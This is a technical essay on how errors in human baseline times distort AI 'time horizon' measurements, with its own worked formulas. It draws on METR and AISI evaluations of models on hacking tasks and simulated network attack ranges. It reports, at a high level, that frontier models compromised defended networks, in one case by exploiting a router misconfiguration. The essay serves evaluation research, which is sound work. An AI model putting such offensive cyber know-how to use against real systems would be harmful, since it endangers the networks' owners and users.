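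Dean's forecast defines an AI's "hacking horizon" as the time T for which the AI can solve half of the hacking tasks that would take a top five-person professional team T, at no greater cost than the team. The forecast starts from *Cybench*'s first solve times. Dean expects real hacking to be harder than CTF challenges, because organizers choose problems that someone can solve, whereas a team facing a real system may have to try about five approaches before one works. Dean therefore equates a perfect score on *Cybench*, whose hardest task took 25 hours, with a hacking horizon of only 5 hours.

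Dean converts team time into person-hours by multiplying by five, without adjustment. A 400-hour horizon becomes 2,000 person-hours, or the work of 250 top hackers in an eight-hour day. Dean recognizes that bigger teams include weaker members but can also specialize and work in parallel, and guesses that these effects roughly cancel out, while acknowledging uncertainty about how to model them. Because Dean measures team time, a five-hour horizon represents 25 person-hours, whereas METR's would represent five, so the two aren't comparable without a conversion.

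### Timing both groups on the same tasks

No study discussed here has timed elite hackers and ordinary professionals on the same tasks under the same conditions. An evaluator could do so with 24 new, private tasks covering web attacks, cryptography, reverse engineering and memory exploits. Each task would take a professional between 15 minutes and a working day. Three people from top-ranked CTF teams or exploit development groups and three working penetration testers with the relevant specialty would attempt each task alone, without AI. They would log their active hours, and the evaluator would include failed attempts in a survival analysis. A few five-person teams could attempt a separate random sample of the tasks to show how a team's time relates to one person's.

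At an average of three hours each, the 144 solo attempts would take 432 hours and cost about $86,000 at the $200 an hour that Lin and colleagues paid. Elite specialists would probably charge more. Based on METR's error figures, the measured ratio between the two groups' times on a single task would usually be accurate only to within a factor of about 2.3. If the true ratio were similar on every task, the average over all 24 would usually be within 20% of it.

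The evaluator could then run the same models on the tasks, with one agent design and token budget, and calculate a horizon from each group's times. If professionals took about four times as long as elite hackers on every task, evaluators could convert either group's times into the other's and publish both. But if the ratio were 2 on web attacks and 20 on memory exploits, no single conversion would work. Evaluators would have to choose the group that matched their question, and a horizon based on elite times would not be comparable with METR's software horizon.

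## How baseline errors change a time horizon and its trend

Errors in human times change a model's horizon, but many readers care more about how fast horizons grow. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in January 2026 that the growth rate is fairly robust to such errors. Adding random errors to the human times had little effect on METR's results. Kwa doesn't expect even errors related to task length to change the doubling time much, because METR's tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000. He also reports his colleague Tom Cunningham's objection that most of METR's longer tasks have no timed attempts, so a consistent error in their estimated times could distort how much progress seemed to speed up in 2025.

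Both can be right, because the effect of a baseline error depends on its form and on the range of task lengths used to measure the trend. The calculations below use one invented example, in which the geometric mean task length is one hour, a model's true horizons are four hours at 50% success and one hour at 80%, and the best models' true horizon doubles every five months.

### The same factor on every task

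Suppose an evaluator records c times the true time for every task. The model's successes and failures stay the same, so the whole success curve slides along the time axis:

measured horizon = c · true horizon

Every model's horizon changes by the same factor c, so the doubling time D is still five months. But the date when the measured horizon reaches a given length moves by D · log₂ c months.

If the people timed were champions who worked twelve times as fast as ordinary professionals, c would be 1/12 and the four-hour horizon would be measured as 20 minutes. That is a difference of 3.58 doublings (log₂ 12), so the measured horizon would reach any given length about 18 months later than one based on ordinary professionals' times.

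An 18-month shift matters a lot for a safety threshold, but long forecasts depend more on the doubling time. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, horizons start at o1's 39 minutes and double every 218 days, so models would reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving o1's horizon would add 0.6 years to that, while doubling the doubling time would add 4.8 years.

### Errors that depend on length

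An evaluator may overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones, or do the opposite. A simple version is

log t′ = a + k · log t

where t is the true time and t′ the recorded one. When the true horizon doubles, the measured horizon grows by a factor of only 2^k, so it takes D/k months to double. If k is 0.6, five months reads as 8.3. The earlier example of compressed expert estimates has exactly this k. If k is above 1, progress looks faster than it is.

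How far k can stray from 1 depends on the range of task lengths. Let R be the ratio of the longest true time to the shortest, and let F be the factor by which t′/t changes between those two tasks. If the change is steady on a logarithmic scale,

k = 1 + log F / log R

Suppose the evaluator records the correct length for the shortest task but three times the true length for the longest. If the longest task is 10,000 times as long as the shortest, k is 1.12 and a true doubling time of five months appears to be 4.5 months. If the tasks range only from 15 minutes to eight hours, k is 1.32 and the same doubling time appears to be 3.8 months.

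Kwa's argument therefore works well for a trend that runs from seconds to hours, but Cunningham's objection concerns a much shorter range. Suppose the true horizon grows from two hours to eight in ten months, and the evaluator records the two-hour tasks correctly but the eight-hour tasks as 16 hours. The measured horizon doubles three times instead of twice, so the doubling time appears to have dropped from five months to 3.3. If the evaluator instead records the eight-hour tasks as four hours, the measured horizon doubles only once, which makes steady progress look like a slowdown and could hide a real acceleration.

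### Random errors in measuring each task

A person timed on a task may be unusually quick or slow, so the recorded time is the true time multiplied by a random factor. If x is the base-2 logarithm of the true time and w that of the recorded time, then

w = x + error

Suppose the true times have a standard deviation of two doublings, so that about two thirds of the tasks take between 15 minutes and four hours, and the errors have a standard deviation of one doubling. The reliability r is the share of the variation in recorded times that comes from real differences between tasks:

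r = 2² / (2² + 1²) = 4/5

A task with a very long recorded time probably got it partly because the person was slow, so its true time tends to be closer to the average. If m is the average of x, tasks recorded at w have an average true value of m + r(w − m). The model succeeds half the time where this average equals H, the logarithm of its true horizon. The measured horizon is therefore at

w = m + (H − m)/r

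The model's true horizon is two doublings above the average task, so its measured horizon is 2.5 doublings above it, at 5 hours 39 minutes. A weaker model with a true horizon of 15 minutes would have a measured horizon of about 11 minutes. The errors raise the measured horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, which steepens the trend. Each true doubling counts as 1/r measured doublings, so a true doubling time of D is measured as rD, and five months is measured as four.

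These results are exact if the times and the errors are lognormally distributed and the success curve is a cumulative normal curve. METR uses a logistic curve, which is close to a cumulative normal.

So random errors don't simply cancel out, but they matter less when task lengths vary widely. The error sizes METR has measured correspond to a standard deviation of about 1.1 doublings for one timed attempt and 1.5 for an expert estimate. The table applies the formula to tasks whose lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, though the formula is only approximate for such tasks.

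| Range of true times | Source of every human time | Reliability | Five months reads as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 10,000 | Three timed successes | 0.97 | 4.9 months |
| Factor of 10,000 | Expert estimate | 0.87 | 4.3 months |
| 15 minutes to 8 hours | Three timed successes | 0.83 | 4.2 months |
| 15 minutes to 8 hours | Expert estimate | 0.48 | 2.4 months |

A set of security tasks that leaves out trivial exercises is closer to the last two rows than to METR's suite. If its human times were mostly expert guesses with purely random errors, horizons could appear to double twice as fast as they really do.

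### True times that scatter around an estimate

Expert estimates can also go wrong in a way that doesn't affect the trend. If an expert gives several similar-looking bugs the same time and is right on average, the true times scatter around the recorded one:

x = w + error

Statisticians call it Berkson error when true task times scatter around the recorded times. Tasks recorded at four hours still take four hours on average, so the 50% horizon and its doubling time don't change. But each recorded length now covers a mixture of easier and harder tasks, which flattens the success curve. If the curve has standard deviation s with correct times and the scatter has standard deviation σ, the flattened curve has standard deviation √(s² + σ²).

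On a normal curve, the 80% point is 0.84 standard deviations below the 50% point. The invented model's 80% horizon is two doublings below its 50% horizon, so the curve's standard deviation, s, is 2.38 doublings. A scatter of one doubling in the baseline times raises s to 2.58, which puts the 80% horizon 2.17 doublings below the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon therefore falls from 60 minutes to 53.

AISI reports 80% horizons for hacking and uses expert estimates for most of its tasks, so Berkson error in those estimates would make its horizons too short. If estimates are also less precise for long tasks, the gap between the two horizons would widen as models improved, and the 80% trend would look slower than it is.

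The table compares the four kinds of error for the invented model. In the row with k = 0.6, the baseline time for one-hour tasks is correct.

| Error in the human times | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 h | 1 h | 5 months |
| Every time 12 times too short | 20 min | 5 min | 5 months |
| Long tasks too short and short ones too long, k = 0.6 | 2 h 18 min | 1 h | 8.3 months |
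| Random measurement error of one doubling | 5 h 39 min | 53 min | 4 months |
| Berkson scatter of one doubling | 4 h | 53 min | 5 months |

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, describes measurement error and Berkson error with a single straight line that gives the average true log time for each recorded log time. The same line covers every row of the table. If its slope is q, then

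measured doubling time = q · true doubling time

The value of q is 1 for a constant factor or Berkson scatter, 1/k for an error that depends on length, and r for random measurement error.

### Which sources produce which errors

First solve times combine several errors. The fastest team's lead over the median is probably not a constant factor, because teams' times vary more on some challenges than on others. Suppose 1,000 teams attempt one challenge with a median of 30 minutes and a small spread (s = 0.5 in the formula for the fastest team), and another with a median of eight hours and a larger spread (s = 1). The first solve times are 6 and 19 minutes. The medians differ sixteenfold but the first solve times only about threefold, so k is about 0.42 and a doubling time of five months would be measured as 12 months. Time that teams spend on other challenges adds large random errors, which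 bias the doubling time in the opposite direction.

The error in timed baselines is mostly random and shrinks as more people succeed. Dropping failed attempts also makes long tasks look shorter, which pulls k below 1. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they may be underestimating the pace of improvement for this reason.

When expert estimates span a narrow range, as Lyptus Research's times for vulnerabilities in real software do, the cause may be Berkson error or a k below 1. Berkson error doesn't change the trend in the 50% time horizon, but a k below 1 makes that trend look slower. Only timed attempts can show which kind of error is present. Experts' random mistakes act like measurement error.

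Records of real work can stretch the scale instead. Suppose an evaluator assumes that exploit developers always work full time. If a developer worked full time on a one-week project but only quarter time on a year-long one, the longer project took 13 times as much work, but the evaluator records it as 52 times as much. Then k is 1.54, and a true doubling time of five months is measured as 3.2 months.

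The formulas also assume that the error in a task's time is unrelated to whether models solve it. *BRIDGE* breaks this assumption because it infers human times from models' results. A task that is unusually hard for models is assigned too long a time, so the success curve is too steep and the 80% horizon is too close to the 50% horizon.

### Short and long tasks from different benchmarks

Evaluators often take short tasks from one benchmark and long tasks from another, and the two may have different biases. Suppose the true horizon grows from 4 minutes to 4 hours 16 minutes over 30 months, doubling six times, or once every 5 months. If the times for the short tasks are correct but those for the long tasks come from contest winners who needed a quarter of a professional's time, the measured horizon ends at 64 minutes, having doubled only four times, or once every 7.5 months. If the times for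 the long tasks are instead four times too long, the measured horizon doubles eight times, or once every 3.75 months. Most of the distortion appears as the horizon moves from one benchmark to the other, and evaluators could easily mistake it for a change in the pace of AI progress.

Kwa and colleagues found a real example when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from well-known software projects. Its human times are estimates of how long a fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on this benchmark, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from the same period. To check the estimates, METR timed its contractors on six of the SWE-bench tasks.

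| Estimated range | Time used for the horizon | Contractors' average time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 min | 3.9 min | 32.9 min (4 tasks) | 8.4 |
| 1–4 h | 120 min | 131.6 min (2 tasks) | 1.1 |

The two groups are 4.9 doublings apart by the estimates but only two by the contractors' times, so k is about 2.5. That alone would turn 143 days into 58, more than enough to explain the gap. Individual horizons fit this explanation too. Claude 3 Opus, the weakest of the six models compared, had a horizon 7.8 times as long on METR's tasks as on SWE-bench Verified, whereas o1's was slightly shorter on METR's tasks.

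Six timed tasks are too few to establish k precisely, and the estimates may be right, since they are for someone who knows the code. Familiarity seems to save a larger share of the time on short fixes. In METR's experiment on its own code, a contractor took 16 times as long as a maintainer on a five-minute fix but less than six times as long on a 20-minute one, though the contractor's solution to the longer one needed changes. Choosing different people for the baseline can therefore change the time horizon's trend as well as its level.

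Revised human times may also have lengthened the measured doubling time in offensive security. Peters found a doubling time of about five months for models since 2019, and the later Lyptus study found 9.8 months. Peters's human times ran from one second to 25 hours, or 16.5 doublings, and the Lyptus study's ran from 5 seconds to 6.8 hours, or 12.3 doublings. If the new times were the old ones on a compressed scale, k would be about 0.75, and Peters's doubling time would rise from five months to 6.7. By this rough calculation, the revised times explain about a third of the difference. The studies also used different models, tasks and limits, and any of these could account for the rest.

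### METR's tests of its own human times

Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of random errors by multiplying every task's time by a random factor, based on how much their baselines varied. They did this 10,000 times and recalculated when models would reach a one-month horizon. They also tried using only times from contractors whose ability they were confident in, then each task's fastest time, then its slowest. The results were largely robust to these changes.

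Switching from the fastest person's time to the slowest's, though, mostly multiplies the times by a constant factor, which can't change the doubling time. Adding noise shows the effect of more noise but doesn't remove the noise already in the times.

In March 2026, Alexander Barry tried to remove the effect of random error in the human times in an analysis for METR, using a method called SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). Barry added increasing amounts of noise to the times, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizons with no noise. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, while its 80% horizon rose by 9%. The formula for random measurement error predicts both directions of change for a strong model. Barry can't rule out any reduction in the 50% horizon from zero to 60%.

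The correction barely changed the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, so it would slow the recent trend. A 36% reduction is 0.65 of a doubling. If horizons had appeared to double five times in 20 months, and only the final horizon needed this correction, the doubling time would rise from 4 months to 4.6.

SIMEX corrects too much if some of the error is Berkson error, as Zhao points out. In the invented model, where the true horizon is 4 hours, random measurement error raises the measured horizon to 5 hours 39 minutes. Adding the same amount of noise again raises it to 8 hours, a factor of 1.41, and dividing the measured horizon by 1.41 correctly gives 4 hours. With Berkson error, the measured horizon is already correct. If the recorded times have a standard deviation of two doublings, the added noise still raises it by a factor of 1.41, so SIMEX wrongly lowers it to 2 hours 50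 minutes. Since added noise raises the horizon in both cases, the rise doesn't show which kind of error the data contain.

METR gives every RE-Bench task the same eight hours, so at least some of its error is probably Berkson error. If random errors were the only problem, I think the 36% reduction would therefore be more likely too large than too small.

METR has given reasons why baseline times could be consistently too long and why they could be consistently too short. Barry expects the times for most of the longest tasks to be overestimates, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the times for long tasks are underestimates, because they dropped failed attempts. METR's current results page says its times are probably too long for an expert, because its contractors lacked the background that professionals have in their own jobs. Barry's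 simplest test was to cap every task at eight hours, which lowered recent 50% horizons by 10–15%. The cap limits the effect of overestimating long tasks but can't detect underestimates.

### Outside critics

*How to game the METR plot*, a post on LessWrong, counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that contained the best models' horizons in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of one- to two-hour tasks, but its horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours. With so few tasks, a wrong human time on two or three of them could noticeably change a model's horizon. A reader replied that the measurements are noisy and easy to game, but that the conclusion of exponential progress is hard to attack.

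Another LessWrong post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, bases a model's horizon on where its performance curve crosses that of METR's contractors. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well as the contractors on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on this measure would be only 35.9 minutes. The horizon is probably this sensitive because the two curves are nearly parallel, so a small change in either moves the crossing point a long way. The post's author agrees that METR needs better human baselines, but replies that the estimated date for reaching human level moves only from early to late 2026.

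Korenblit, a data science student, modelled METR's individual timed attempts and found more extreme errors than a log-normal distribution predicts, especially on the slow side. The formulas above assume normally distributed log errors, so they may understate the effect of one badly mistimed task. Taking the median of several people's times would help, but most tasks have too few attempts.

The source of the human times can even reverse a conclusion. Zhao used repeated runs to test whether a model's risk of failure rises as it works through a task. In METR's larger task suite, nine of the ten strongest models appeared to show a rising risk. None did when Zhao used only the tasks that people had been timed on. Zhao lists errors in the human times and a different mix of tasks as possible explanations.

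In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Moss objects to the 80% horizon in particular, because "80% success" could refer to a task of typical difficulty for its length or to an average over all tasks of that length. According to Zhao, the choice moves the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. Baseline error accounts for only part of this, since tasks of equal length also differ in difficulty for models. In a reply on the LessWrong copy of the post, someone apparently at METR concedes that METR just reads the 80% point off its original curve and adds that Barry is working on a Bayesian analysis.

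Moss also found that four differently shaped trends fit METR's data equally well but give very different forecasts. If the data can't distinguish those shapes even when the human times are taken as correct, they can't show whether a slight bend comes from faster progress or from bias in the human times for long tasks.

Baseline error may also help explain why Nguyen and Fithian found tasks of 2 to 30 minutes almost equally hard for models. They assume that METR measured its human times well. But if the time contractors spent on instructions and submission varied between tasks, one short task could look several times longer than another of similar difficulty.

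Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the tasks themselves as unrealistic, an objection that more accurate human times wouldn't answer.

### Baseline error beside token budget and task choice

The table converts the effects of several factors on a 50% time horizon into months of progress, assuming the horizon doubles every five months. The figures come from different models and task sets, so they show only the rough size of each effect.

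| Change | Factor | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Using champions' times, if they are ten times as fast as professionals | 10 | 17 |
| Raising GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two to ten million tokens in the Lyptus study | 3.4 | 9 |
| A different sample of tasks in METR's suite, in either direction | about 2 | 5 |
| Removing random baseline noise for Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 | 3 |
| A different success curve for METR's recent models | up to 1.5 | up to 3 |
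| Counting METR's failed human attempts | 1.3–1.5 | 2–3 |
| Capping METR's tasks at eight hours | 1.1–1.2 | 1 |

Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in METR's horizons, and random baseline noise is smaller. But for hacking horizons, evaluators haven't agreed on whose time to use as the baseline, and that choice could affect the horizon more than everything else in the table. It doesn't change the trend if champions are faster by the same factor on every task.

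Estimates of the trend differ less than estimates of the horizon. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell by 21%, from 165 days to 131, while the horizon of one GPT-4 version fell by 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR attributes the faster trend to the new mix of tasks, but it also updated the human times of 26 existing tasks, so task choice doesn't explain the whole change. Random measurement error at a reliability of 0.8 would shorten the doubling time by about as much.

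A fixed token budget can also bias the trend. AISI notes that recent models benefit most from larger budgets, so its token limit restricts the best models most and makes progress look slower, as a k below 1 does. Underestimating the human times for long tasks would add to this error, while overestimating them would partly cancel it and could make the trend look right by accident.

### Reporting practices that would show the error

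The usual checks can't reveal a shared error in the human times. METR computes its confidence intervals by resampling tasks and runs while keeping each task's human time fixed. AISI recalculated its doubling time with each model left out in turn, but every model's time horizon is based on the same human times, so a bias in the times for long tasks would remain whichever model was left out.

Evaluators could include this uncertainty by drawing a new human time for each task in every resample, with wider errors for estimated times than for measured ones. They should also vary k, because independent errors on each task can't represent a bias that affects all the long tasks together. A simpler option is to halve and then double the times of all untimed long tasks, and publish the doubling time in each case. If the 2025 acceleration disappeared when those times were halved, readers would know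 that it depended on the estimates.

It would also help to publish a table listing each task's human time, the source of that time, and how many people attempted the task and how many succeeded. Evaluators who keep their tasks private could still release this table. Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting each task's difficulty for models against its human time. Colouring the points by source would show whether the trend jumps between tasks with first solve times and tasks with estimates. A jump could reflect differences between the tasks rather than baseline errors, but evaluators could still use it to decide where to time more people.

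Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of model ability, which don't have to be in hours, would be a useful second trend line. If the time horizon suddenly grows faster while estimated ability rises steadily, the cause is probably the human baseline times or the relationship between time and difficulty.

The most useful addition would be an estimate of q. The evaluator would choose tasks at random from the whole suite, time a qualified person on each, and regress the log of the new times on the log of the recorded times. One person per task is enough, because random errors in the new times make the slope less precise but don't bias it. The analysis would have to include failed attempts as lower limits on the new times, or the slope would be too low.

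With METR's error sizes and recorded times that have a standard deviation of two doublings, 30 tasks would be enough to estimate q to within about ±0.34. If the estimate were 1, a measured doubling time of five months would be compatible with a true doubling time of 3.7 to 7.6 months. With 100 tasks, that range would narrow to 4.2–6.1 months.

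## Whether human times can be set for tasks longer than a working day

Recorded human times are hardest to check against new ones for the longest tasks, which now distinguish the best models. In May 2026, AISI reported that two models had completed nearly all of the longest tasks in its main set of hacking exercises. Harder tasks will usually take a specialist more than a day.

### AISI's suite and its trend

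AISI calls this set its narrow cyber suite. Each task is a self-contained exercise in finding and exploiting a weakness, for example by reverse engineering a program or attacking a website. The longest task has a human time of 12 hours, and only six have times of eight hours or more. Most of the suite's human times are expert estimates, and AISI has few timed attempts at the six longest tasks.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons on the suite were doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% success. By February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Horizons grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second.

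AISI tested the newer estimate by leaving out one model at a time, which gave doubling times from 4.1 to 5.0 months. That range is much narrower than the revision AISI had just made, so it is a poor guide to how much new models could change the estimate. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above the 4.7-month trend. AISI could not tell whether these results were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

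### Why near-perfect success leaves no horizon

Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks in every run. GPT-5.5 solved five of them in every run, and the sixth in every run once AISI lifted the token limit.

The usual way of fitting the success curve does not work when a model never fails. Suppose a model succeeds in all ten runs on a 12-hour task, and the curve has METR's average slope of 0.6.

| Assumed 50% horizon | Chance of success in one run | Chance of ten successes in ten runs |
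|---|---|---|
| 12 h | 50% | 0.1% |
| 48 h | 77% | 7% |
| 192 h | 92% | 42% |
| 768 h | 97% | 76% |
| 3,072 h | 99% | 92% |

A longer horizon always fits better, so there is no best estimate. A few failures on other tasks make a finite estimate possible, but that estimate depends on how the curve continues beyond 12 hours, where the suite has no tasks. This is why AISI's error bars for the two models extend so far upwards.

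The results set only a weak lower limit. Repeated runs of the same task usually have the same outcome, so six tasks solved on every run are closer to six observations than to sixty. A model that could solve only 61% of all tasks of this length would still have a 5% chance of solving the six in the suite.

METR had the same problem with software tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to a nearly exhausted task suite. Small technical choices also start to matter. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the penalty that keeps the fitted curves from becoming too extreme. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier models' horizons less.

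### What the token limit does to the meaning

AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task because, without the limit, their success rates are too high for it to calculate a time horizon.

At least some of the failures under the token limit occurred only because the model ran out of tokens, as GPT-5.5 did on the sixth long task. AISI's figure is therefore the length of task that a model can complete reliably on a small token budget. A model that did the same work with half the tokens would get a longer horizon even if it could not solve anything new.

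AISI staff have since measured the effect of larger budgets in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), using results from 71 CTF tasks with up to 50 million tokens each, 20 times the suite's limit. They found that larger budgets substantially improved results in cybersecurity and several other fields, and that newer models usually scored higher at large budgets. They compare a tight budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure, and recommend reporting results across a range of budgets. For a time horizon, that would mean a curve instead of a single number. But the horizon could not be measured at budgets where a model solved every task, so the curve would end once the model could solve even the longest tasks.

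### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Cyber ranges could supply longer tasks because they chain many steps together. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI says the attacker starts with network access and faces no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026), human experts would need about 20 hours to complete it, an average of 37.5 minutes per step.

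In AISI's tests, with up to 100 million tokens, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. AISI left its ranges out of the time horizons because it had only two at the time, and a quick calculation supports that decision. If The Last Ones were the only task, with a human time of 20 hours and a slope of 0.6, that difference of three runs would put Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 32 hours and GPT-5.5's at 7.5 hours.

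The 7.5-hour figure also conflicts with GPT-5.5's record on the narrow suite. On the same curve, a model that succeeds at least 95% of the time on a 12-hour task should succeed about 92% of the time on a 20-hour one, but GPT-5.5 succeeded 30% of the time, with far more tokens.

One possible reason is that long chains magnify small failure rates. If success at each of the 32 steps were independent, a model would need a 98.4% success rate per step to finish the range six times in ten, and 96.3% to finish it three times in ten. Another possible reason is that the 20-hour total is too low. An evaluator can get such a total by timing someone on the whole range, asking for one overall judgement, or adding up estimates for the steps. These three methods can give quite different totals.

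AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, was harder for models, and none solved it until the newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts. But a lower success rate does not show that the range would take a person longer. An evaluator who inferred a human time from the success rate would be assuming the relationship between human time and model success that a time horizon is supposed to test.

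### Zero Energy

Both ranges simulate weakly defended networks. AISI responded to the models' progress by building harder ranges with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and in December 2026 it published results for the hardest, Zero Energy.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network of a fictional research company, divided into three separately administered parts for corporate work, management and research. The attacker starts on a machine that can reach the network, but has no passwords for it. To succeed, the attacker must recover the research administrator's password hash, which is enough to take control of the Windows machines in the research part.

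Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. The table shows how OpenAI's models did with their cyber safeguards off.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 h | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 h | $429 |
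| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. All of these hours are model running time, not human time.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, 29 times the narrow suite's limit of 2.5 million. At the same average price, 2.5 million tokens would cost about $6, while a professional paid $200 an hour would cost $2,400 for the suite's 12-hour task. A horizon measured under the limit is therefore a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could do with the same model.

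Setting a human time for Zero Energy is harder than for The Last Ones because AISI did not plant a route through it, so nobody could list the steps in advance and estimate each one. An expert could now estimate the time needed to follow a route that a model found, but that would leave out the work of finding it, which was much of the task. According to Zorz, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The five months spent building the network are no substitute for a human time either, since a network can take more or less time to build than to break into.

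The more direct way to set a human time is to give specialists the same starting machine and conditions as the models and measure how long they need. When the models were tested, the range's computers were running automated protection, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the attack. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it worked badly in the simulation.

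The router was also misconfigured, which let the models fake connections from inside the network and reach protected services without first taking over the outward-facing machines. Suppose specialists attempted a corrected version and needed 200 hours, including 60 on those machines. A model that skipped that stage would have completed at most a 140-hour task.

### METR's horizons pass a working day

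METR has extended its software measurements past a working day. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours.

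Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the added tasks are estimated to take people far longer than the original ones. The 27-hour horizon therefore probably depends more on expert judgement than METR's early horizons did. METR also added tasks that no script can score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Without an agreed standard for success, such a task can't be used to measure a horizon, even if the human time is known exactly.

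Measuring a 27-hour horizon requires tasks much longer than 27 hours, because the evaluator has to see where the success rate falls. With a slope of 0.6, a model with that horizon would succeed 20% of the time on tasks of about 134 hours, or more than three working weeks. At the pace of growth METR currently estimates, the best models' 50% horizon would reach 134 hours in a little over eight months.

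### Paying people to work for several days

Timing people on multi-day tasks is expensive but feasible. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that two attempts at each of 50 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. At the same hourly rate, the same number of attempts at 134-hour tasks would cost over four million.

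An evaluator could start with far fewer than 50 timed multi-day tasks, and even a dozen would be useful. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that adding long tasks to METR's suite made its confidence intervals for recent models significantly tighter.

The best argument for paying specialists to attempt these tasks is that only real attempts can reveal an error that all the estimators share. A few specialists working on Zero Energy for a week might also have found the router mistake before the models did.

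Time is a bigger obstacle than money. A 134-hour attempt takes more than three weeks of full-time work, and security specialists usually have other jobs. By the time an evaluator had recruited people, replaced those who quit and collected the finished attempts, the time horizon of the best models might have doubled once or twice more. Long attempts are also harder to supervise. METR's contractors could record their screens throughout an eight-hour task, but nobody can easily check whether someone working for weeks asks a chatbot for advice in the evening. The evaluator also has to decide whether to count ideas that people have overnight.

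Long tasks also restrict who can take part. ErnestScribbler found that METR's doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tested, but could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on harder tasks. If it had, the measured times for long tasks would be too short and the estimated rate of progress too slow. Multi-day hacking tasks would make this mismatch in skill more likely, because an evaluator would tend to offer them to the few people with a good chance of finishing.

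### Adding up the steps

A cheaper method is to split a long attack into steps, as Google's researchers did with historical attacks, then set a time for each step and add up the times. Each step can be short enough for an evaluator to time someone doing it, and a specialist can more easily estimate how long a task will take when it is an hour of familiar work than when it is three weeks of unfamiliar work.

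Errors in the estimates for individual steps do not simply add up. In a hypothetical range with 32 steps, a typical specialist needs 37.5 minutes per step, or 20 hours in total. An expert estimates the time for each step. As in METR's data, about 80% of the estimates are within a factor of 4 of the correct time, and they are as likely to be too long as too short. If the errors are log-normal, the estimated total depends on how strongly they are correlated.

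| Errors on different steps | Typical total | Range containing 80% of totals |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 34 h | 26–48 h |
| Half of the variance shared | 26 h | 10–72 h |
| Identical | 20 h | 5–80 h |

Unrelated errors partly cancel, which makes the range in the first row fairly narrow. But the typical total is 70% too long, because an estimate four times too long adds 112 minutes to the sum, while one four times too short removes only 28. An evaluator who knew the size of the errors could correct for this by dividing the total by 1.7.

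Errors shared across steps do not cancel out, however many steps there are. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a fourfold error equals more than nine months of progress.

Adding up correct times for the steps can still give the wrong total. Suppose specialists' times on each step vary as much as those of METR's successful contractors. If a specialist's speed on one step is unrelated to their speed on the next, most people will get badly stuck somewhere in the 32 steps, and the typical person will need about 28 hours for the whole range. If slow people are equally slow on every step, the typical total stays at 20 hours.

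The sum also leaves out work between the steps. An hour spent on a wrong lead at each of ten of the 32 steps would add ten hours. But someone who attacks the whole network learns things early on that speed up later steps, and someone timed on step 25 alone would have to learn them from scratch. Wrong leads probably add more time on a range like Zero Energy, where nobody knows the route, than on one whose builders arranged the steps in order.

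### Stopping at the longest timed task

Evaluators could instead stop assigning human times beyond the longest task on which they have timed people, and report horizons such as "more than 12 hours". This is honest, and it is enough for a safety threshold set at one working day. But nobody can calculate a doubling time from a series of lower limits, so governments could not tell how fast hacking ability is growing.

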